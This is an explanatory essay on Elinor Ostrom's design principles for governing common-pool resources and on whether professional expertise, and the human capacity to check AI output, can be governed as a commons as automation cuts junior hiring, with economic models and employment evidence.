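# Governing professional expertise and human oversight capacity as a commons

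## Shared resources and Ostrom's eight design principles

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, forest, pasture or irrigation system, is one where it is hard to exclude users and each user's take leaves less for others. For much of the twentieth century, economists expected the people sharing such a resource to ruin it unless a government took charge or someone split it into private holdings. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, gathered cases in which users had governed the resource themselves, some for more than five hundred years, and identified eight common features, which she called design principles. She drew them from mountain villages and farm canals, but they may also be relevant to a profession's pool of skilled people, whom many employers rely on but no single employer pays to train.

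### Types of good

Economists sort goods by two properties. Excludability is how easily a provider can keep people from using the good. Subtractability is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Each property can be high or low, which gives four types of goods.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude users** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: a weather forecast |
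| **Easy to exclude users** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Toll good: a theatre performance |

Both properties come in degrees, and neither is inherent in a good. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) argues that they depend on the technology and institutions of the day. For example, anyone with an aerial could once watch a television broadcast, but encryption turned some channels into toll goods. Whether something is a common-pool resource therefore depends on the tools and rules in place.

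In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) added a distinction between the resource system, a stock, and the resource units people take from it, a flow. In a fishery, the fishing ground is the stock and the tons of fish caught are the flow. Many boats can share the ground, but a fish landed by one is no longer available to the others. A renewable stock lasts if, on average, people take units from it no faster than it replaces them.

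### Hardin's pasture

The biologist Garrett Hardin did much to make the pessimistic view famous with "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in the journal *Science* in 1968. He imagined a pasture open to all, where a herder who adds a cow keeps the whole gain but shares the damage to the grass with everyone. If there are a hundred herders, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 in damage to the pasture, the owner bears only 0.2 of that damage. He therefore adds the cow, and so does everybody else, until the pasture fails. A herder who holds back doesn't save any grass, because the others' animals eat it. Hardin concluded that the users could not free themselves and that someone outside had to impose a solution. His later encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, cites satellite pictures from 1974 that showed an irregular dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. Investigators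 on the ground found a fenced private ranch whose owners rotated their herds over five sections. The ranch had plenty of grass, while the land around it, which was open to any nomad, was bare.

Ostrom did not dispute Hardin's logic, but she argued that he had described open access, where nobody has made rules about who may enter or how much they may take, and that most historical commons had such rules. In *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000), she accepted that the standard theory predicts well where users are strangers or cannot communicate, and objected only to applying it everywhere. Hardin later narrowed his claim to an "unmanaged" commons.

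### Taking water and keeping up the canal

Eighty-four farmers who drew water from the Benacher and Faitanar canals near Valencia, Spain, met at a monastery in May 1435 to approve written regulations. The regulations specified who had a right to the water, how to share it in good years and bad, how to divide maintenance work, which officials to elect, and what fines rule-breakers would pay.

Sharing the water in a canal is an appropriation problem, which involves limiting how much each user takes. Water used on one field cannot be used on another, so a farmer near the head of the canal who leaves his gate open too long leaves those at the far end without water. Maintaining the canal is a provision problem, which involves getting users to help create or maintain the resource. Clearing silt improves the flow to every field, including those of farmers who didn't help. Those farmers are free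 riding, or benefiting without contributing, and if enough farmers do this, silt blocks the canal.

The two problems make each other worse. A farmer at the tail end of an irrigation canal who seldom gets his share of water has little reason to help maintain the canal, and Ostrom observed that when quarrels over who takes what become severe, users may refuse to do any upkeep.

Rules can solve both problems, but a set of rules is itself a public good for the group. Everyone benefits from the rules and their enforcement, including people who did not help write the rules or confront a neighbour who was stealing water, so each person can leave that work to others. Ostrom called making the rules a second-level dilemma and enforcing them a third-level dilemma. Some groups organise patrols even though the standard theory implies that people who cannot stop themselves from overgrazing cannot organise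 a patrol either.

### The eight principles

Besides Valencia, Ostrom's long-lived cases included Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents signed articles of association in the 1480s, and the Japanese mountain villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. Their rules varied enormously. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalled spending weeks trying to tie success to specific rules and thinking herself "a dope" for failing. She then looked instead for general features that the surviving systems shared and the failed ones lacked.

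The first principle is clearly defined boundaries, both for the resource and for the group that may use it. Törbel's written rules barred non-citizens from sending animals to the summer pasture. With this boundary, villagers who limit their own grazing know that outsiders will not take the grass they leave.

The second principle, congruence, is that rules should fit local conditions and that what people take should be proportional to what they contribute. In some Swiss villages, a household could send only as many animals to the summer pasture as it could keep through the winter, so its share of the grass depended on what its own farm could support. In Valencia, each irrigated plot carries a right to water in proportion to its size.

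The third principle, collective choice, is that most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. The farmers on each Valencian canal meet every two or three years to elect a syndic, a chief executive who must own and farm land on that canal. Local people notice early when a rule no longer suits the river, and they have less reason to break a rule they can change.

The fourth principle is monitoring, in which people who are users, or who answer to them, check the state of the resource and the conduct of its users. Most of the Japanese villages hired "detectives" who rode through the commons every day in pairs, looking for intruders. In some villages the job was prestigious for a young man, while in others all eligible men took turns. One village had no patrol and let anybody report a violation.

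The same villages illustrate graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the breach. A detective could settle an occasional infraction by demanding cash and sake, which he kept. The village took the illegal harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. The most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment. Penalties also depended on the circumstances. A detective in Hirano once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises before the official opening day. They thought the headman had set the date too late to save their crops. Their fine was a donation to the village school.

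Honest people can also interpret the same rule differently, so the sixth principle is quick and cheap conflict resolution. Valencia's water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the Apostles' Door of the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals act as judges and rule immediately, without lawyers and in front of many onlookers. The syndic whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision.

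The seventh principle is that governments recognise, at least minimally, the users' right to organise. Swiss grazing associations write and revise their own statutes, and the village, the canton and the federation all treat them as legitimate. Without such recognition, anyone who loses a vote can appeal to outside officials, so the group can change its rules only if everyone agrees.

The eighth principle, nested enterprises, applies to resources that are part of larger systems. Small units manage local matters, while wider bodies deal with those that involve several units. In Valencia, the irrigators on each canal run their own affairs, but the syndics of all seven canals also sit as a second tribunal, which decides when the shared river is low enough to need special procedures.

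### Why small penalties work

Monitoring and graduated sanctions matter most for people who comply only if others do. Many users will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe most of their neighbours are following it, but this cooperation is fragile because they cannot watch their neighbours all day. A farmer who suspects others of taking water at night loses by holding back and feels foolish. If he starts taking water too, he confirms the next farmer's suspicion. A known patrol helps sustain the belief that others are complying, so those who want to comply can keep doing so without fearing exploitation.

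The small size of the first penalty puzzled Ostrom. She had spent fifteen years studying police forces, and the economics of crime taught that a penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from the offence. In many self-governed systems, the first fine fell far short of that. In the Ingram and Hong chapter, she explained that a first sanction works mainly as information. It shows the offender that people noticed but still trust him enough to ask for only a token payment, and it shows everyone else that breaches are discovered. Ignoring an infraction would start a decline in compliance, while punishing someone harshly for one mistake would drive away a member who might have stayed loyal. Only repeat offenders face a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

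In the hills of Nepal, Ostrom saw a cow in an enclosure in the middle of a village and learned that it was in "cow jail". If a farmer ignored a verbal warning about water or maintenance, three adult members of the irrigation group could agree to take a cow from his fields. Everybody knew whose cow it was, and the village council gave out its milk until the farmer paid a modest fee.

These arrangements don't last if monitoring takes too much effort. Some groups make mutual monitoring almost effortless by organizing the work so that people see each other do it. In a Peruvian irrigation system studied by the anthropologist Paul Trawick, farmers water one block of adjoining fields before moving to the next, so the people waiting for water are standing beside the person using it.

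### Later tests

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) is the fullest test. It scored 91 studies from 1 to 5 on how strongly they supported the principles. The average was 3.73, a little under "moderately supportive". The nine purely theoretical papers averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from theoretical argument rather than fieldwork.

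They also coded 77 individual cases, marking whether the community had managed its resource successfully and whether each feature was present. They split three of the principles in two. Few case studies discuss every principle, so the totals differ from row to row.

| Feature | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
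| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users take part in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Quick, cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
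| Recognised right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common among the successes, and every association except the one for nested enterprises was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The size of the difference varied widely, though. Many failed commons had monitors, but almost none had monitors who answered to the users, or a fair match between what people gave and what they got. Nesting and official recognition were also present in most of the failures.

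These are correlations in small samples, and Cox and colleagues could code only what the original studies reported. The causation can also run the other way. One study they cite found that guarded forests in the Indian Himalaya were in worse condition than unguarded ones, apparently because villagers hired guards once the forests were already in poor condition. The evidence for self-government in general is better than the evidence for any single principle. A study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, which Ostrom summarises, controlled for terrain and size and found that farmer-governed systems were in better repair, delivered more water and grew more food than government-run ones.

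Cox and colleagues proposed a revised list that separates user boundaries from resource boundaries, and fit with local conditions from the balance of benefits and contributions. It also divides monitoring into watching the users and watching the condition of the resource, since a group can police its members strictly and still not notice that the fish are disappearing. They accepted the most important criticism they found, that the list is incomplete because it omits factors such as trust among users, the nature of the resource and the influence of outside markets. Of the individual principles, the one on boundaries drew the most complaints, chiefly that it is too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as the rains shift, so a sharp boundary is hard to draw. A few critics doubted that a group with strong social ties needs sanctions at all,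 and pointed to a district of Zimbabwe where villagers preferred long negotiation.

### Limits

The principles describe institutions that already exist. Whether a group will build one in the first place is a matter of expected gains and costs, which Ostrom wrote as an inequality. Let B_N be what a user expects to get under new rules and B_O what he gets under the old ones. He will support a change only if

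B_N − B_O > C₁ + C₂ + C₃

where C₁ is the time and effort of agreeing on the rules, C₂ the short-term cost of changing how he harvests, and C₃ the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep. If the inequality fails for everyone, nothing happens. If it holds for a coalition strong enough to carry the decision, new rules can pass even though others lose by them.

All three costs should be higher in large groups, but the evidence on size is mixed. Two studies of irrigation systems, one with up to 300 users and the other with up to 475, found no link between the number of users and performance, and some small forest groups could not find enough people to patrol. Ostrom guessed that moderate-sized groups do best. There is little evidence beyond the scale of a community. Cox and colleagues thought several principles would plausibly apply at larger scales, but said they had no data to show it.

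Inequality among users can help or hurt cooperation. A wealthy member who depends on the resource may pay for most of the organising and get the others to join. An industrial fishing fleet that can sail elsewhere doesn't depend on any one bay, and will take more fish than the villagers who expect their grandchildren to work there. Local elites can also take control of the rule-making and leave their neighbours with the burdens.

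Outside authorities can undo a working system of local management, or keep one from forming. Two forests in Nepal, Dhulikhel and Jyalachitti, lie in the same ecological zone and have similar users. In Dhulikhel the municipality banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always gathered, and the local authorities paid the guards. Compliance was poor and the forest deteriorated. In Jyalachitti the users wrote their own rules after 1992 and paid and supervised two guards themselves, and the forest grew back. Markets can have a similar effect to outside authorities without anyone intending it, because villagers who earn their living elsewhere have less reason to attend meetings about the forest.

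A resource may be hardest to govern when its condition is difficult to observe. Users organise when they notice scarcity, and they can adjust in time only if they have a reliable, easily obtained indicator of the stock's condition. When catches vary widely from year to year, as they did in the California sardine fishery before its collapse, neither fishermen nor scientists can easily tell overfishing from natural variation.

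Ostrom chose cases that offered clear information rather than sampling at random. She left out situations in which users could do major harm to outsiders or form a cartel large enough to move prices. Failure is common even in promising places. Trawick notes in *Successfully governing the commons* that most ethnographies of irrigation in the Peruvian Andes found conflict and waste. Peris-Albentosa (2015) argues in *Las huertas valencianas* that the accounts of Valencia, a classic case, by Ostrom and two earlier scholars need updating in light of research since the 1980s.

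The principles describe institutions that lasted, and meeting all eight does not guarantee that an institution will last. Ostrom doubted that any list could be both necessary and sufficient, and she worried that planners would apply hers as a blueprint. In her chapter in the volume edited by Ingram and Hong, she recast the principles as questions for the people involved to work through. For example, they should ask who monitors the system and whether those people have a good reason to do it well.

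## Whether professional expertise is a shared resource in Ostrom's sense

Ostrom's principles are for common-pool resources, and professional expertise only partly fits that description. The resource here is an expertise pool, meaning the practitioners in a field who can do and judge its work without automated help, together with the training that produces their successors. An hour that an expert spends working for one employer is unavailable to others, just as a fish caught by one boat is unavailable to the rest. But skill declines without practice, so an expertise pool is more likely to suffer from neglect than from overuse.

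### Lovett's argument

In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), Nolan Lovett of NATO Special Operations University in Belgium argues for treating expertise as a commons that artificial intelligence (AI) could deplete. The argument rests on three premises.

He starts by observing that organisations depend on people they did not train. They hire experienced staff from a common pool and rely on experts they never employ, such as specialists they consult in a crisis and regulators who inspect their industry.

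Organisations are also hard to exclude from these benefits. In Ostrom's terms, a firm that hires no novices is free riding when it recruits people its competitors paid to train, which economists call poaching, or when it benefits from competent regulators.

The remaining premise is that organisations can degrade the pool by ending the junior work that renews it. Senior analysts and engineers learned their judgment by doing routine tasks under supervision. A firm that automates those tasks keeps the whole saving, while the loss of a future expert falls on every organisation that might have hired one. This loss also takes much longer to notice than a shrinking catch does in a fishery. The experienced people on the market today were hired as novices 5 to 20 years ago, so Lovett estimates that if firms had stopped hiring novices in 2023, the shortage would not show until 2030 to 2045.

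Lovett argues that nobody had to govern the pool of expertise before because of an "accidental alignment". Firms hired novices to do novices' work, and the novices gained expertise by doing it. If AI does that work instead, the profession stops renewing itself, even though no firm has decided that it should.

Lovett presents depletion as a prediction and does not claim that any profession has already run out of experts. Early data on employment and skills give the prediction some indirect support. It applies only where AI takes over the tasks novices learn from and schools cannot easily teach the same things. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed because people learn them largely through physical practice. The argument also assumes that AI still needs human oversight in work that matters. If AI became reliable enough to work without oversight, people might lose their jobs, but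 organisations would no longer need the experts they lacked.

### Checking AI output for substance

Lovett argues that people can check AI output properly only if they have skill of their own, a claim he calls the "Validation Tether". He distinguishes two kinds of checking. Surface validation means looking for bad formatting, contradictions and obvious nonsense, which people can learn by working with AI. Substantive validation means finding the error in something that looks right. A financial analyst might notice that a risk assessment is mathematically correct but starts from a bad assumption, or a software engineer might see that code which runs today will be hard to maintain. The ability to do this is a form of verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker they normally use.

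Finding such errors plausibly takes deep knowledge, at least where nobody can test the answer mechanically. It is less obvious that people must gain this knowledge without AI. Lovett's reason is that people develop judgment by struggling with hard problems and correcting their own mistakes, and an assistant that supplies finished answers removes the struggle. But he accepts that an assistant can teach if it has the user attempt the problem first and then defend the answer. He cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors who had to engage actively with an AI system's reasoning made better diagnoses. Novices therefore need practice in reaching their own judgments, and some of that practice could involve AI.

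One of the experiments Lovett relies on supports a slightly different conclusion from his. Vicente and Matute gave people biased AI recommendations, and 80.7 per cent of the participants noticed errors, yet they kept following the advice. Lovett reads this as surface validation working and substantive validation failing. But since these participants had noticed the errors, they may have lacked the confidence to overrule the AI, and more technical training would not necessarily give them that confidence. Lovett himself adds that checking depends on willingness to question authority as well as on knowledge.

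### Which occupations are vulnerable

Lovett names five factors that affect how vulnerable an occupation is. An occupation is more vulnerable the more AI can do the work that once taught novices, and the more easily employers can break its work into separate pieces to hand over. It is less vulnerable when regulation demands documented expertise and supervised practice, when a failure of expertise would cause immediate and visible disaster, and when a professional association is strong enough to enforce training standards.

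Lovett therefore expects software engineering, financial analysis and legal research to lose expertise faster than medicine and engineering. These predictions are untested, and he doesn't say how to weigh one factor against another. The weighing is difficult for law, which he lists among the strictly regulated professions even though he puts legal research among the most vulnerable kinds of work. Licensing protects the profession as a whole, but it doesn't protect the tasks on which young lawyers learn.

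### Hours and skill

*The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems*, by Ostrom and two colleagues, stresses that common-pool resources differ from public goods because they are subtractable, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. Lovett defines the expertise pool as "non-rivalrous in access but collectively degradable", so one organisation's access does not reduce what is available to others. Taken literally, this makes the pool a public good that can decay. The pool is easier to classify if we consider experts' hours and their skill separately.

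A pathologist reading one hospital's slides cannot read another's at the same time. Her hours are subtractable, so they pose an appropriation problem, like the water in a canal. Employers usually solve it by bidding for her time, and the one that pays can exclude the others, so her hours are much like a private good. The problem is harder where experts give their time for free, for example by reviewing research papers or answering calls from colleagues elsewhere. No price discourages people from asking for too much, so the users need quotas or some other way to share the time.

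A pathologist does not use up her skill by reading slides. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, made a similar distinction for scholarly information. One person's use of an idea takes nothing from anyone else's, but the library that stores the books deteriorates unless someone invests in its upkeep. Skill needs upkeep too, and much of that upkeep consists of using it. Unlike a fishing ground, which recovers when it is left unused for a season, a surgeon's skill declines after a season without operating.

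This makes skill mainly a provision problem. A firm that cuts junior posts may be hiring no more experts than before, but it has stopped contributing to the supply, like a farmer who takes his usual share of water but doesn't help his neighbours clear the canal. Lovett's comparison of the firm to Hardin's herder adding a cow is misleading because the herder increases his use of the resource.

The two problems are connected because novices also need senior people's time to learn. If employers fill all of that time with urgent work, none is left for teaching. AI could make this worse by allowing one senior person to oversee much more output, since her employer would then give up more output for each hour she spends teaching.

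| Part of the expertise pool | Does use leave less for others? | Can an employer keep others out? | Main problem | Kind of rule it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' hours | Yes | Yes, if it pays for them | Appropriation | A price, or a limit on what each user takes |
| Skill of current practitioners | No, practice maintains it | Only while they stay | Provision | A minimum amount of practice |
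| Training of new practitioners | No, but it takes up senior people's hours | No, because rivals can poach | Provision | A duty to train, or to pay those who do |

Most rules for a fishery or a pasture limit use, but limiting the use of a skill would do harm, so rules for skill have to set a minimum amount of use. One example is a recency-of-practice rule, which lets a person keep working in a role only if they have done enough of its work recently. Monitoring has to change too. A patrol can count cows, but nobody can see that a practitioner has lost a skill while software is doing the task, so someone has to measure how well the person performs without it.

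Ostrom's principles can still apply to expertise, since her irrigators had to maintain canals as well as share water. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that governance makes something a commons, while subtractability affects how hard it is to sustain. For an expertise pool, though, the match between what members contribute and what they receive is likely to matter more than limits on what they take. That match was also one of the features that best separated successes from failures in the cases Cox and colleagues coded.

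### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an industry has ten firms and every novice who completes training eventually brings the industry a benefit of 160. The firms share this equally, at 16 each, because any of them may end up hiring the trained person or relying on her work. Training her costs 100, including her wages and her teachers' time. One firm pays all of this, but it also gets the value of the work she does while learning.

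| | Novice's work is worth 90 | AI cuts its value to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's share of the benefit | 16 | 16 |
| Value of the novice's work | 90 | 20 |
| Cost of training | −100 | −100 |
| **Trainer's gain** | **6** | **−64** |
| Gain to the other nine firms | 144 | 144 |
| **Gain to all ten firms** | **150** | **80** |

Before AI, the firm that trains a novice gains slightly, so it trains out of self-interest, and the other nine firms benefit without any agreement. This is Lovett's accidental alignment. Once AI does most of the novice's work, the firm would lose 64 by training and stops, although the industry would still gain 80.

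More generally, let B be the total benefit, n the number of firms, v the value of the novice's work and c the cost of training. A firm acting alone will train if

B/n + v > c

while the firms together gain if

B + v > c

With these figures, a single firm stops training once the novice's work is worth less than 84, even though the firms together would gain from training a novice whose work was worth nothing. A small amount of automation could therefore end training that was still well worth having for the firms as a group.

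Suppose each of the ten firms trains one novice after AI arrives. Each firm gets 16 from each of the ten novices and another 20 from its own novice's work, at a cost of 100, so it ends up 80 ahead. A firm that drops out while the other nine continue gets 144. Every firm does better by dropping out whatever the others do, but if they all drop out, they all get nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to train would not solve it, because each firm would gain by breaking the promise. If the other nine firms each paid 8 to the firm that trains a novice, all ten would be 8 better off for every novice trained. But each firm would still prefer the others to pay, so the industry would need a way to enforce the payments.

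This result depends on the number of firms and the size of the benefit. With two firms instead of ten, the trainer would receive half the benefit and break even, so the problem should be milder in industries where a few large employers dominate. If AI made trained experts so much less useful that the benefit fell from 160 to below 80, the firms would lose by training even as a group, and it would be sensible to stop.

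### Who pays for training

The example treats training as something firms pay for and novices receive for free. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, gave the classic reason to doubt this. General training makes a worker more productive at other firms as well as at the one that provides it. As *Do Some Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* explains the theory, a firm must pay a trained worker what she is now worth elsewhere or lose her. The firm can't recover the cost of training her, so it will train her only if it bears none of that cost. The worker pays instead, usually by accepting a low wage while she learns, and earns more afterwards.

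Lovett cites Becker for the prediction that firms chronically underinvest in general skills. But training need not fall short if workers can pay for it themselves, because a rival that hires a trained worker then takes nothing the first firm paid for. The shortage arises when workers can't pay.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains why novices often can't pay for their training. They have little money, and they cannot easily borrow because a lender cannot repossess what they have learned. They can pay only with their labour, and automation reduces its value. They can accept a low wage, but not one below zero. In the invented example, if 40 of the training cost is the novice's wage, the firm would still lose 24 even if she worked for nothing.

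*The AI Becker problem*, on the site Silicon Continent, describes how law firms have traditionally paid for training. A firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers her salary and repays the firm for training her before she can leave. If software did the review instead, the firm would have to train her at a loss and hope she stays.

Ide's model also shows that training can get worse without any fall in the number of junior jobs. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's level of skill. When the best experts automate routine tasks, they need fewer novices, so some novices learn from weaker experts instead and later pass on that lower level of skill to the next generation. Counting trainees would not reveal this decline in the expertise pool. If automation saves supervision time, though, the best experts may be able to take on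 more novices than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the harmful case better, but that evidence does not yet cover where the displaced novices go.

Firms do pay for general training. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) surveyed theories that explain this by imperfections in the labour market. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, by the same economists, showed that obstacles to changing jobs can compress wages, so that training raises a worker's output more than her pay. If training adds 10 to her output and 6 to her pay, the firm keeps 4, which gives it a reason to pay for a skill she could use anywhere.

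Their *Why Do Firms Train?* gives another reason: an employer knows more about its workers' ability than rivals do. This gives it some power to pay them less than they are worth, and so earn a return on training them. The model has two stable outcomes. In one, few workers quit and firms train a lot, while in the other, many workers quit, employers have less power over wages, and firms train little. An industry could conceivably move from the first outcome to the second if AI led many firms to stop training and recruit experienced people from one another. Firms that wanted to keep training would then find it less worthwhile.

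The invented example therefore assumes a labour market like Acemoglu and Pischke's. In Becker's competitive market, most of the 160 would go to the trained worker as higher pay, leaving little for the firms to share. The example may also exaggerate the trainer's loss, because a firm that keeps many of the people it trains will get more than a tenth of the benefit, though after AI arrives it would need half to avoid a loss.

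AI may also make training more valuable, a possibility the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo studied in *Training in the Age of AI*. As Rayo explained in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI does the simple work for which firms once needed novices, but it also helps advanced trainees and experts do more. Their model compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, further advances in AI could make the whole career unviable. Lovett's depletion is thus one of two possible outcomes, and which one occurs in a given field depends on whether AI improves faster at replacing novices or at assisting experts.

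### Who the users are

In Ostrom's cases, such as the Valencian canals, the people who used the resource also made the rules and lived with the results. In an expertise pool, these roles often belong to different people. Employers decide which tasks to automate and how many novices to hire. Practitioners have the skills and usually make up the bodies that set professional standards. If nobody catches an error, a patient or client may suffer.

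Lovett thinks Ostrom's work is most relevant at the level of professional associations, and notes that medicine, law and engineering have strong ones. But these associations mostly govern practitioners. An association may be able to suspend a doctor who has not practised enough, but it usually can't make her hospital give her the practice, and it has even less power over a bank that stops hiring junior analysts. If the employer automates the work, a recency-of-practice rule may punish the practitioner for a decision she did not make. This is a serious mismatch with Ostrom's third principle, under which the people bound by the rules help to make them, because the employers whose decisions matter most are often not bound by the rules.

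Practitioners may not want a larger pool either. Experts can charge more when they are scarce, so an association might respond to a fall in training by protecting its current members. Ostrom left potential cartels out of her study, so her cases offer little guidance on how to keep associations from doing this. The mismatch is smaller in professional partnerships, such as many law and accounting firms, where the owners who decide what to automate are themselves practitioners.

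Other writers identify different users of the shared resource. Brannon and Burbach (2021), in *Sustaining Hospitality Talent Pools Through a Common Pool Resource Lens*, treated hospitality firms as the users of a shared supply of staff. They blamed shortages on firms competing for workers instead of sustaining the supply together, and proposed industry talent pools based on Ostrom's principles, though they said the idea still needed testing. In comments included in P2P Foundation's *Labor Unions as Common Pool Management Groups*, Tom Walker says he thinks workers should manage their labour as a commons through unions. He reports sending Ostrom a draft in 2010, and says she replied that she "had not thought about labor as a common pool that could be exhausted", but could now see the similarity.

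An employers' group could bind the firms that automate, but it would have an interest in keeping wages low. A union would represent the people whose skills are at stake, though it could only bargain over automation, not decide it. Employers and workers would probably both need to help make the rules for governing a pool of expertise, along with the public where mistakes could cause serious harm.

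### Uneven protection within a profession

Lovett treats the occupation as the unit to study. Reda Sadki, who works on training for health workers, objects in *Health workforce development in the Age of Intelligence* that a single occupation can be well governed at the top and hardly governed lower down. Sadki describes the commons in global health as "stratified, not absent".

He compares two typical health officials. One manages a national health programme in Nigeria or Ghana. She has taken courses that counted towards promotion, and a mentor reviewed her outbreak investigations and sent them back for revision. The other is a district immunisation officer three administrative levels below. She attended a two-day workshop and spent a decade working out by herself why children in three settlements kept missing their vaccinations. Both have real expertise, but no institution planned how the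 district officer would acquire hers.

The formal system can renew itself where it exists. Field epidemiology programmes in Africa run two-year apprenticeships, with a target of one mentor for every five trainees. In Zambia, members of the first cohort mentored the third. But Sadki argues that the factors Lovett expects to protect an occupation, such as regulation and strong professional bodies, weaken towards the district level. If so, expertise will disappear first in the districts, where the fewest people would notice the loss.

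Sadki also thinks health systems teach junior staff to defer by dismissing what frontline workers observe as anecdote. Those workers may then not challenge a fluent AI system even when they know its advice is wrong for their district. Lovett had listed willingness to question AI among the conditions for good checking, and Sadki adds that institutions can undermine it. His account draws on experience and policy documents rather than measurements of skill at each level, and his own organisation offers the kind of peer learning he recommends. His objection is still a good reason to apply Ostrom's principle of nested enterprises within a profession, because a national association could keep its senior members in practice yet know little about how a district office trains its staff.

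## Evidence that automation weakens the supply of experts

Automation could shrink the pool of expertise in three ways: employers may hire fewer novices, those they hire may learn less, and practising experts may lose skills they no longer use. Each claim needs its own evidence. Payroll records can show a fall in hiring, but testing whether people learn less with an assistant takes other evidence, such as experiments, which can't show how many of those people will find a job.

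### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The largest body of evidence is on hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly take over, and tracked employment by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

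Between 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment kept growing even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

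An earlier version of the study reported a widely quoted 16 per cent relative fall by September 2025. It compared workers within the same firm to remove shocks that affected the whole firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simpler comparison because it needs no modelling choices, and by that measure the shortfall was already 15 per cent in July 2025. When they improved their data processing, the within-firm estimates changed more than the raw trends did, so the older figure is less reliable.

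Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The study also used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations where users tend to hand over a task from those where they tend to work on it with the AI. Youth employment fell in the first group, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in automation, and did not fall in the same way in the second.

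These findings all fit Lovett's prediction that firms will stop hiring novices once AI does novices' work. But the records are of jobs, not training places, and the affected occupations include customer service as well as software development. If a call centre hires fewer people, a profession may not lose any future experts.

### Whether AI is the cause

Rising interest rates are a weak explanation for the harm to these young workers, even though American rates started rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for interest-rate sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked.

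Education is a more serious rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the gap to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the adjusted gap is 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pandemic may have damaged graduates' schooling, and employers may have noticed. Or AI may be good at the written-down knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. We can't tell from the payroll data which is right. But exposed jobs that employ few graduates have also lost young workers, so education is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

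Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their 2018–2019 position. They have since fallen about 17 points below it, which the end of the boom does not readily explain. How much remote work accounts for the link between AI and junior hiring remains in dispute. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as the payroll data allowed and still found the link.

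The payroll sample also does not cover the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large census survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed occupations doing better than their peers. The finding therefore looks sound for finance and software, which Lovett considers especially vulnerable, but doubtful for teaching or medicine.

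Evidence from Denmark is often contrasted with the American results. As Ide summarises it, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that Danish workers had widely adopted chatbots and reorganised their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings. Base pay hardly moved in the American payroll study either. Firms there adjusted by hiring fewer people, which a study of earnings could miss, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Two other studies that Ide cites disagree more directly with each other. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms and left senior employment alone, while Johnston and Makridis found that younger workers gained jobs and pay.

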